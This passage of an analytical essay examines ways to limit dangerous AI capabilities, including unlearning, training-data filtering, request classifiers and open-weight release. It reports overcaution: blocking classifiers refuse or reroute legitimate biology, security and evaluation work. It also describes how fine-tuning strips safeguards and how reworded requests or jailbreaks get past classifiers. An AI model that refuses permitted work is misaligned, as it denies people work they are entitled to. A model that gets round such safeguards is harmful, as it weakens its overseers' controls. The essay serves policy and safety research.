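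averaged over both sets. Here h is the activity in one chosen layer of the model and h₀ is the activity in the same layer of the frozen copy. The first term compares the activity for a dangerous text x_f with a random direction u, scaled up by c. Reducing it replaces whatever the model had understood about the text with noise. The second term penalises any change in the activity for an ordinary text x_r, and α sets how much that matters. Only three layers need to change, which makes the method cheap.

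An earlier version, called CUT, used a more elaborate direction. Li and colleagues prompted the model to be a novice in a subject, then an expert, and used the difference between the two patterns of activity. They reported these results for CUT on two open-weight models, where guessing would score 25% on each test:

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
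| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

RMU also reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to near chance while mostly preserving general knowledge. But the model's accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply in virology and computer security, even on harmless introductory material. The overall score barely reflects this loss because these are only 2 of the 57 subjects. If a model's accuracy in both fell from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing, and each subject counted equally, its average would fall by only 1.2 points.

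Part of the problem was that the ordinary text came from general Wikipedia articles, which didn't specify which parts of virology the model should keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the problem to the method itself, which disturbs all the features in a layer regardless of what they represent, even though harmful and useful knowledge overlap there. Better targeting might reduce the loss, but someone would still have to decide which virology is acceptable.

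Unlearning may also hide knowledge without erasing it. Li and colleagues concede that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. Hiding the knowledge may be enough for a closed model. An automated attack made the original Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Someone who has the weights can usually restore the knowledge with a little further training, so researchers designed filtering methods meant to keep working after a model is released.

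### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the cyber capabilities of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. It writes in the launch post that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities, meaning that it tried to lower them without lowering the rest. The post doesn't explain how. Anthropic also added classifiers to block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for access through a verification programme. It had just restricted a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that these tests could shape Mythos Preview's eventual public release.

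Opus 4.7 is better at general programming than Opus 4.6. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that cyber ability stayed at about the same level. If the two abilities would normally have risen together, Anthropic held back cyber ability without much visible damage to programming.

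That condition is uncertain, because Anthropic did not publish results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, a gap that the security blog jcmunera calls intentional. But Mythos Preview was more capable in general, so some of the gap would probably have existed anyway. Opus 4.7 also outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 66.3%, so the reduction left plenty of ability in place. Whatever Anthropic did, it did not find a lasting way to separate the two skills, given the unplanned cyber gains in Opus 5 three months later.

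### Blocking its use

Anthropic took a different approach in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Access to Mythos 5 is restricted, while Fable 5 is open to the public and uses classifiers to screen requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and work on building cutting-edge AI. Flagged requests are either refused or answered by the weaker Opus 4.8, with a message telling the user about the switch.

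Blocking leaves the dangerous capability in the weights but keeps most users from reaching it. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because classifiers detect those tasks and Opus 4.8 handles them instead. This matters because Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits, and Anthropic thinks that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers who want biological or chemical weapons. Blocking also keeps the full capability available to approved users, while filtering and unlearning do so only if the developer keeps a second version.

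The safeguards seem to have little effect on most people. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to gmagazine, a website that summarised Anthropic's launch material. But they restrict a great deal of legitimate science. Fable 5 passes on most biology and chemistry requests instead of answering them itself, because the answers could also help someone with bad intentions. Anthropic plans to give approved biologists access without this restriction.

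The disruption was much greater in one coding evaluation. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 tasks, gmagazine reports that classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls to the model, spread over 26% of its attempts. For Opus 5, they flagged 5% of calls, spread over 4% of attempts. These figures are second-hand, but they fit other accounts of the change. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by thezvi, gives an expected reduction of 85%, close to the 88% drop in flagged calls on FrontierBench.

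Blocking may have distorted the comparison between the models. Opus 5 solved 43.3% of the tasks at its highest effort setting, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. If Fable 5's flagged attempts were of average difficulty, we can estimate its success rate on the attempts it handled alone. That rate would be about 39% if Opus 4.8 took over the flagged attempts completely and succeeded at its usual rate, or about 46% if every flagged attempt failed. Blocking could therefore account for anything from about half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 to all of it.

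*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A regulator that wants outside evaluations would therefore have to give evaluators access to the unblocked model, or they may measure the fallback model instead.

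Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

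Only about 1 in 100 flagged requests is harmful, because harmful requests are rare. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the harmful share of flagged requests is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

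The 9,999 mistakes affect just 1% of harmless requests, but they won't be spread evenly, since a request for a cake recipe looks nothing like an attack. If security workers sent 2% of the harmless requests and all the mistakes fell on them, they would lose half of their requests. This is probably why Fable 5 interrupted so few sessions overall but so much of one technical evaluation.

A second check can remove many of the mistakes. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Opus 5 monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. If a second stage confirmed 99% of the harmful requests in the example and only 5% of the harmless ones, the system would block 98 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Real results would probably be worse, because the second check is more likely than average to misclassify a request that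 the first one misclassified.

An attacker can keep rewording a blocked request until a version gets through. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. A developer can make this harder by suspending accounts that trigger many flags, but security researchers may be suspended too. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks that took few resources to find have defeated classifiers.

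Blocking is at least easy to adjust. A company can loosen a classifier or exempt a user without retraining the main model. According to *thezvi*, Anthropic now makes fine distinctions in what it blocks. For example, Opus 5 will look for bugs in source code, the code programmers write, but not in compiled programs. A plausible reason is that people who want to fix a program usually have its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The rule is a compromise, since attackers can also get open-source code, and defenders who study malicious software usually have to work from compiled files.

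### Why the cost depends on the field

Cyber skill is especially hard to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Removing enough of the shared skill to hinder attackers would probably make the model worse at programming. Removing only the specialised part, such as the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit, would do less damage to its programming, but defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious and to check that a repair works. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

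Dangerous biology depends more on specialised knowledge. Few programmers, lawyers or translators need a protocol for reconstructing a virus, so a model without one can remain just as useful to them. Token filtering also suggests that knowledge can be removed selectively, since the models lost most of their medical knowledge but kept nearly all of their biology. However, medicine is only a stand-in, and a large subject with its own vocabulary may be easier to remove than the dangerous parts of virology.

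In biology, harmful knowledge is hard to separate from beneficial knowledge. Li and colleagues included the engineering of viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells, among the subjects they wanted to remove from models. They acknowledged its value for gene therapy but judged that the general public would gain little from access. Removing it would deprive gene therapists of a useful assistant. Anthropic faced the same problem when people used Fable 5, and it handed over most biology requests because it could not reliably tell good purposes from bad ones. A limit on biology therefore hurts a small group a lot, while a limit on cyber skill would hurt many programmers somewhat and security workers the most.

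Li and colleagues wrote questions to measure hazardous chemical knowledge but chose not to make models unlearn it, because they were less sure in this case that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

### When the measured cost was small

These results show that limiting a dangerous capability does not always make a model noticeably worse overall. The efficiency penalty for SGTM was 5 to 6%, and CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's general knowledge score by 1.5 points. Opus 4.7 got better at programming while its cyber ability stayed about the same. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, while still refusing harmful ones at a high rate.

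These results are compatible with the weaker form of the premise, that a limit often takes away something some users legitimately want. A virologist can lose most of what made the model useful while its overall score barely changes. The small losses also come from different circumstances. SGTM has been tested only on tiny models, unlearning impaired knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Opus 4.7's flat cyber performance came from the reduction.

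Removing knowledge that has almost no legitimate use, such as the last steps of assembling a weapon, could have almost no effect on legitimate users. But it might achieve little if the model retains the earlier steps and a capable user can work out the rest. If a developer removes more of the earlier steps, it affects more vaccine researchers and other legitimate users.

The developer of a closed model can reduce that conflict by offering two versions. Li and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues all suggest giving the public a limited model and approved users a fuller one. Much of the remaining burden then falls on people who have a good reason for access but no easy way to prove it, such as a student learning security or a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project. The developer also has to run the approvals and protect the more dangerous version from theft.

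### Withholding the whole model

When a developer trusts none of these measures, it can withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that only a handful of organisations could use it. Anthropic used the delay to test new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, and released Fable 5 less than three months later. But until then, everyone outside the chosen organisations went without the model for all purposes, the vast majority of which had nothing to do with hacking.

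A developer might also withhold a model because of how it behaves, for example if it did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks in tests. The usual classifiers, which look for dangerous requests, would not necessarily solve that problem, because a model can receive a harmless request and then do something its user never authorised.

When a developer withholds a model, the public loses whatever that model would offer beyond the best one they can still use. This loss grows with the delay, but the developer can still release the model later while the weights stay private.

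## What changes when weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Few people dispute this part of the third premise. The other part, that users can remove the safeguards in the weights, depends on whether developers can build safeguards that survive retraining by an attacker. Several groups have run experiments on this since 2025.

### What the developer can no longer do

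All requests to a closed model go through computers that the developer controls. The developer can record them and may notice when a customer sends a series of questions that look harmless individually but together resemble the plan of an attack. People who download a model run it on their own machines or rented servers. The developer can't see what they ask, so it can't step in, and it has less real misuse to learn from when designing the next safeguard.

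If the developer of a closed model discovers abuse, it can suspend the account. A developer that has published its weights can only rely on the licence, which is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly forbade it.

Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are published. If someone finds a wording that gets past a closed model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or adjust a classifier, and every user gets the new version, including the attackers. The developer of an open-weight model can upload a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can't make anyone adopt it. Attackers have good reason to keep the old version, and companies that built products on it keep its flaws until they update. Attackers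 may also study a published model to find weaknesses in other developers' similar closed models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often missed it.

As a last resort, the developer of a closed model can switch it off for everyone. Once the weights are public, the developer can only ask hosting sites to delete their copies.

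A closed developer loses these controls if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get a more capable model than most open-weight ones, possibly before anyone had tested how dangerous it was without its safeguards.

### Access between closed and open

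Developers can also give people partial access. The levels and examples below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the last column follows from who holds the weights.

| Access | What users can do | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | Everything |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one website or app | Midjourney v7 | Monitoring, suspension, repair and withdrawal |
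| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 | The same |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without receiving its weights | GPT-5 | The same, plus which training data to accept |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Licence terms |
| Open weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | BLOOM | Licence terms, if any |

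A developer loses much of its control over a model once users can download the weights. A customer fine-tuning the model through an API could also try to train away its refusals, but the developer can still inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model, keep its classifiers running and shut the customised version down.

A developer can also give auditors full access before a release, or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups. A staged release only helps if the developer can still stop after an early stage. Meta lost that option when users leaked its first LLaMA model. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model further only once they have shown that doing so is safe.

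### How much retraining a safeguard can survive

The Financial Times found in May 2026 that people could remove the safeguards on open-weight models within minutes. A trained refusal is easy to remove because the knowledge it withholds is still in the weights. Unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge itself, has been only a little harder to undo. Attackers could usually reverse it with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each of which adjusts the weights once.

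O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reasoned that knowledge would be harder to restore if the model had never learned it. Before training, they used a keyword list to filter out documents related to dangerous biology. In one version, they used a small classifier to return harmless documents to the last part of the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without, so they could attribute any difference to the missing documents.

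O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with hazardous biology questions written by Li and colleagues, but many turned out to be easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

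O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge.

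The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the documents and questions from Li and colleagues cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That may stop a lone attacker, but a state weapons programme would already employ people who could write such material.

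Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They argue that someone who can find the right document could simply read it. That is a fair point about the small models they tested, but a stronger model could help its user apply a document that the user doesn't understand.

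By the usual rule of thumb, training each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/4,400 of the suggested 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and trained their models to be bad at the unwanted subject. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text and kept the most medical of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that trained the model to make the correct next token in medical text less probable.

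They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict unseen ones as well as an unfiltered model could. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU, the unlearning method from Li and colleagues, was used on top of filtering.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
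| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, and the largest model lost almost none of its ability to predict general text, though it got somewhat worse at biology. But 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of a few hundred scientific papers, or 0.010% of the text the model trained on. That is about 0.2% of the amount in the most medical 5% of the original text. Refuting the premise would take close to the full amount.

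Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held out through 305 million, but the two groups measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a factual question usually requires knowing a particular fact. The 20-fold figure is therefore less impressive than it sounds. On medical exam questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi's main experiments also did not cover medical knowledge supplied in a prompt, and their largest model was about a seventh the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

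OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, and assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards. Before the model's release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker had technical expertise, suitable data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They produced a version that refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

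The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

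The researchers trained the model to use a browser, so their results account for information it can look up, which a test of memorised facts can't do. The results also provide some evidence about weak filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough for others to question the method. The harder problem is that its conclusion has to stay true for as long as copies exist, while attackers' techniques and tools keep improving. The conclusion also applies only to a model weak enough to release without relying on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi, tested safeguards on models too small to be dangerous. So none of the three studies shows a safeguard that holds on a model capable enough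 to need one.

### How much danger one release adds

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make much difference when other open-weight models were already available. This is a question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. The assessor specifies the threat, works out the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the release adds to the risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

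People who oppose restrictions can use this framework to argue as follows.

1. We should judge a release by the harm it adds, compared with a world where the developer kept the weights private.
2. In that world, attackers would still have textbooks, search engines, older open-weight models and whatever they could get out of closed ones.
3. Existing defences would still stop some attacks, and defenders could adapt to others.
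4. A release therefore adds risk only if it lets someone do harm that they could not have done otherwise and that defenders would not stop.
5. For many of the feared harms, nobody has shown that open-weight models do this.

They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict open weights until someone produces that evidence.

The first four premises are reasonable for judging a single release. They also rule out the common mistake of showing that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. The fifth is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but their broader finding was that research on misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was insufficient to measure it, which does not show that the risk is small. Their paper is also from early 2024, and developers have since released models that they could not rule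 out as capable of helping with biological weapons.

Another reply, from Bengio and colleagues, is that small additions can accumulate. If a rule lets each release add at most 5% to the existing risk, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, then after n releases the risk could be 1.05ⁿ times as high as at the start. After 20 releases, it could be about 2.7 times as high even if every developer followed the rule.

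The gpt-oss study illustrates how this could happen. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and concluded that it might add a small amount of biological capability to what those models already offered. They didn't give the rival models the same additional training, so they may have overestimated even that small amount. Whoever released the next model could include gpt-oss in the comparison and reach the same conclusion about a slightly more capable model.

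Always comparing with the same starting date is a flawed fix, because if a dangerous model is already public, blocking a similar one prevents little harm and still deprives people of its benefits. A single developer can't stop risk from accumulating by being careful, because most of the increase comes from other developers' releases. The argument that risk accumulates therefore supports a limit on all developers much more strongly than it supports objecting to any one release.

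### What people gain from open weights

A release can also reduce risk by helping defenders. According to the Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial closed model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China.

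*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, draws a lesson about closed models from this. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for an internal test, so the victim had weaker tools than the models attacking it. The firm adds that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. It also describes commercial models refusing to help security testers who have written permission to attack a client's system. In the firm's view, running an open-weight model locally is currently the only reliable way to do that work.

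Publishing weights lets a hospital or law firm run a model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patient records or privileged documents to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says it uses open models for data that can't leave its own systems, and closed models, which it often finds better, for drafting and general analysis.

Users of open weights are also independent of the supplier. The controls that let a developer withdraw a dangerous model also let it raise prices, weaken a feature, drop a customer or retire a model that someone's business depends on. A downloaded model stays as it is until its user changes it. This helps a government that doesn't want its public services to depend on a foreign company, and a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model. Mishcon de Reya gives another example, work that needs an audit trail for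 a court or regulator.

Researchers often study the weights themselves. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs so that others could investigate how missing training data changes the inside of a model. With a closed model, outsiders usually see only the answers, and these sometimes come from a different model than the one they meant to test. Evaluators of Fable 5 found this when it passed their prompts to Opus 4.8. Bengio and colleagues say that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw. Researchers learn more when the developer also publishes its data and code, because weights alone leave a lot unexplained.

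Open weights also help competition. A small company can adapt a model for legal drafting or medical notes without paying to train one, and companies that sell AI models have to compete with one that anyone can run for the cost of the computing. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They also cite an estimate that open-source software in general will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for open-weight models.

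Most of these benefits don't require a dangerous capability. A clinic can summarise its records privately with a model that reads and writes well but can't attack a network. A rule that covered only models with dangerous capabilities wouldn't hurt such users, as long as open models without those capabilities remained good enough. But the capability that security testers and vaccine researchers need may be the one that regulators want to restrict.

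### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout from an industry letter defending open weights. Amodei writes in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that the company has never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

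His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that it keeps secret. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious flaws. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and the developer can't withdraw the model. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

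Amodei instead supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

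The same tests would be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones. Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models need additional testing because attackers can fine-tune them to remove their protections. A closed model could pass because its classifiers work, but an open one would have to be safe without them, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. The difference in risk justifies this stricter requirement, but it means that even a rule that doesn't mention openness could keep the most capable models closed.

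This is partly why critics suspect Anthropic's motives. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a wealthy laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It considers Anthropic's proposed exemption for less capable models the right structure, but doesn't want AI companies to set the threshold alone.

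The law firm accepts that publishing weights removes nearly every technical control. It mainly objects that keeping them private only delays access, because capabilities spread, thieves get better at stealing models and states obtain what they want anyway. It would prefer defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker already has the same tools. This is good advice for computer security, where defenders can use even a few months' delay to repair flaws before attackers have a model that finds them. In biology, Amodei expects a defence to take years, so the same delay would cover only a small part of the time needed.

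## How soon open-weight models match closed ones

If a government makes the leading developers withhold a dangerous capability, the restriction works only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The fourth premise is that this happens soon. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put open-weight models three to ten months behind closed ones, and they vary partly because researchers measure the lag differently.

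### How researchers measure the lag

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time from the date a closed model first matched or exceeded its score to the date the open-weight model came out. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The lag doesn't show how far ahead the leading models are now. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 came out.

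Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the lag with its Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it put the average since 2023 at three months, or about 7 index points. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, and the first one to pass an open model's score may pass it by a wide margin, so a four-month lag doesn't mean that open developers are four months of work away from the current frontier.

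The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, borrows its method from exam scoring. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the test results, giving each field equal weight. It then looks for the American model with a similar ability.

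CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 points, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance at a task that V4 Pro completes half the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were private. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or the answers may have been in its training data. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. An evaluator can also make an open model look weak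 by setting it up badly, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for cyber ability alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests. The first has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and models get five attempts at each task. In the second, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI then compares the open models' release dates with those of closed models that had similar results. It reports lags of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

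Several groups tested GLM-5.2, including CAISI in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so the effect of the method is easy to see.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of public tests | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| American cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| British short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| American tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
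| British simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag is longest on the simulated networks, where a model must complete many steps in a row. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't manage a long task. On one network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on that network was therefore at least seven months, and may exceed AISI's headline range.

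The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. All these estimates are under a year, well short of the several years that would refute the premise.

### How capabilities spread

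Open-weight developers catch up partly through ordinary research. A developer that sees a rival's product knows that the goal is achievable, and the compute needed to reach a given level keeps falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a January 2025 analysis of how DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published its method, so other developers didn't have to work it out themselves. Theft would be faster still, because a thief could publish a model before its developer released it.

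Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the most disputed way for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. In programming or hacking, an output can record a whole task, including the commands the model ran and how it recovered from errors. Suppliers watch for customers who collect outputs for training, so a developer that wants a lot of data needs many accounts that seem unrelated.

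In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants governments to act against distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Even if the allegation is entirely true, the number of accounts is evidence of how hard the developers tried, but not of how much their models improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and outsiders don't have the data to do that.

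The models themselves provide only hints about whether they were distilled from closed ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity work, suggested that it may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If GLM-5.2 is a copy, it is an incomplete one, since it earned 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8.

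Distillation could also explain why some models are much better at some tasks than others. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for the weak exploit scores of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This is a guess about one model, but it would make sense if the copied model refused to write exploits, because Kimi K3 would then have had no examples to learn from.

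### From Mythos Preview to an open-weight equivalent

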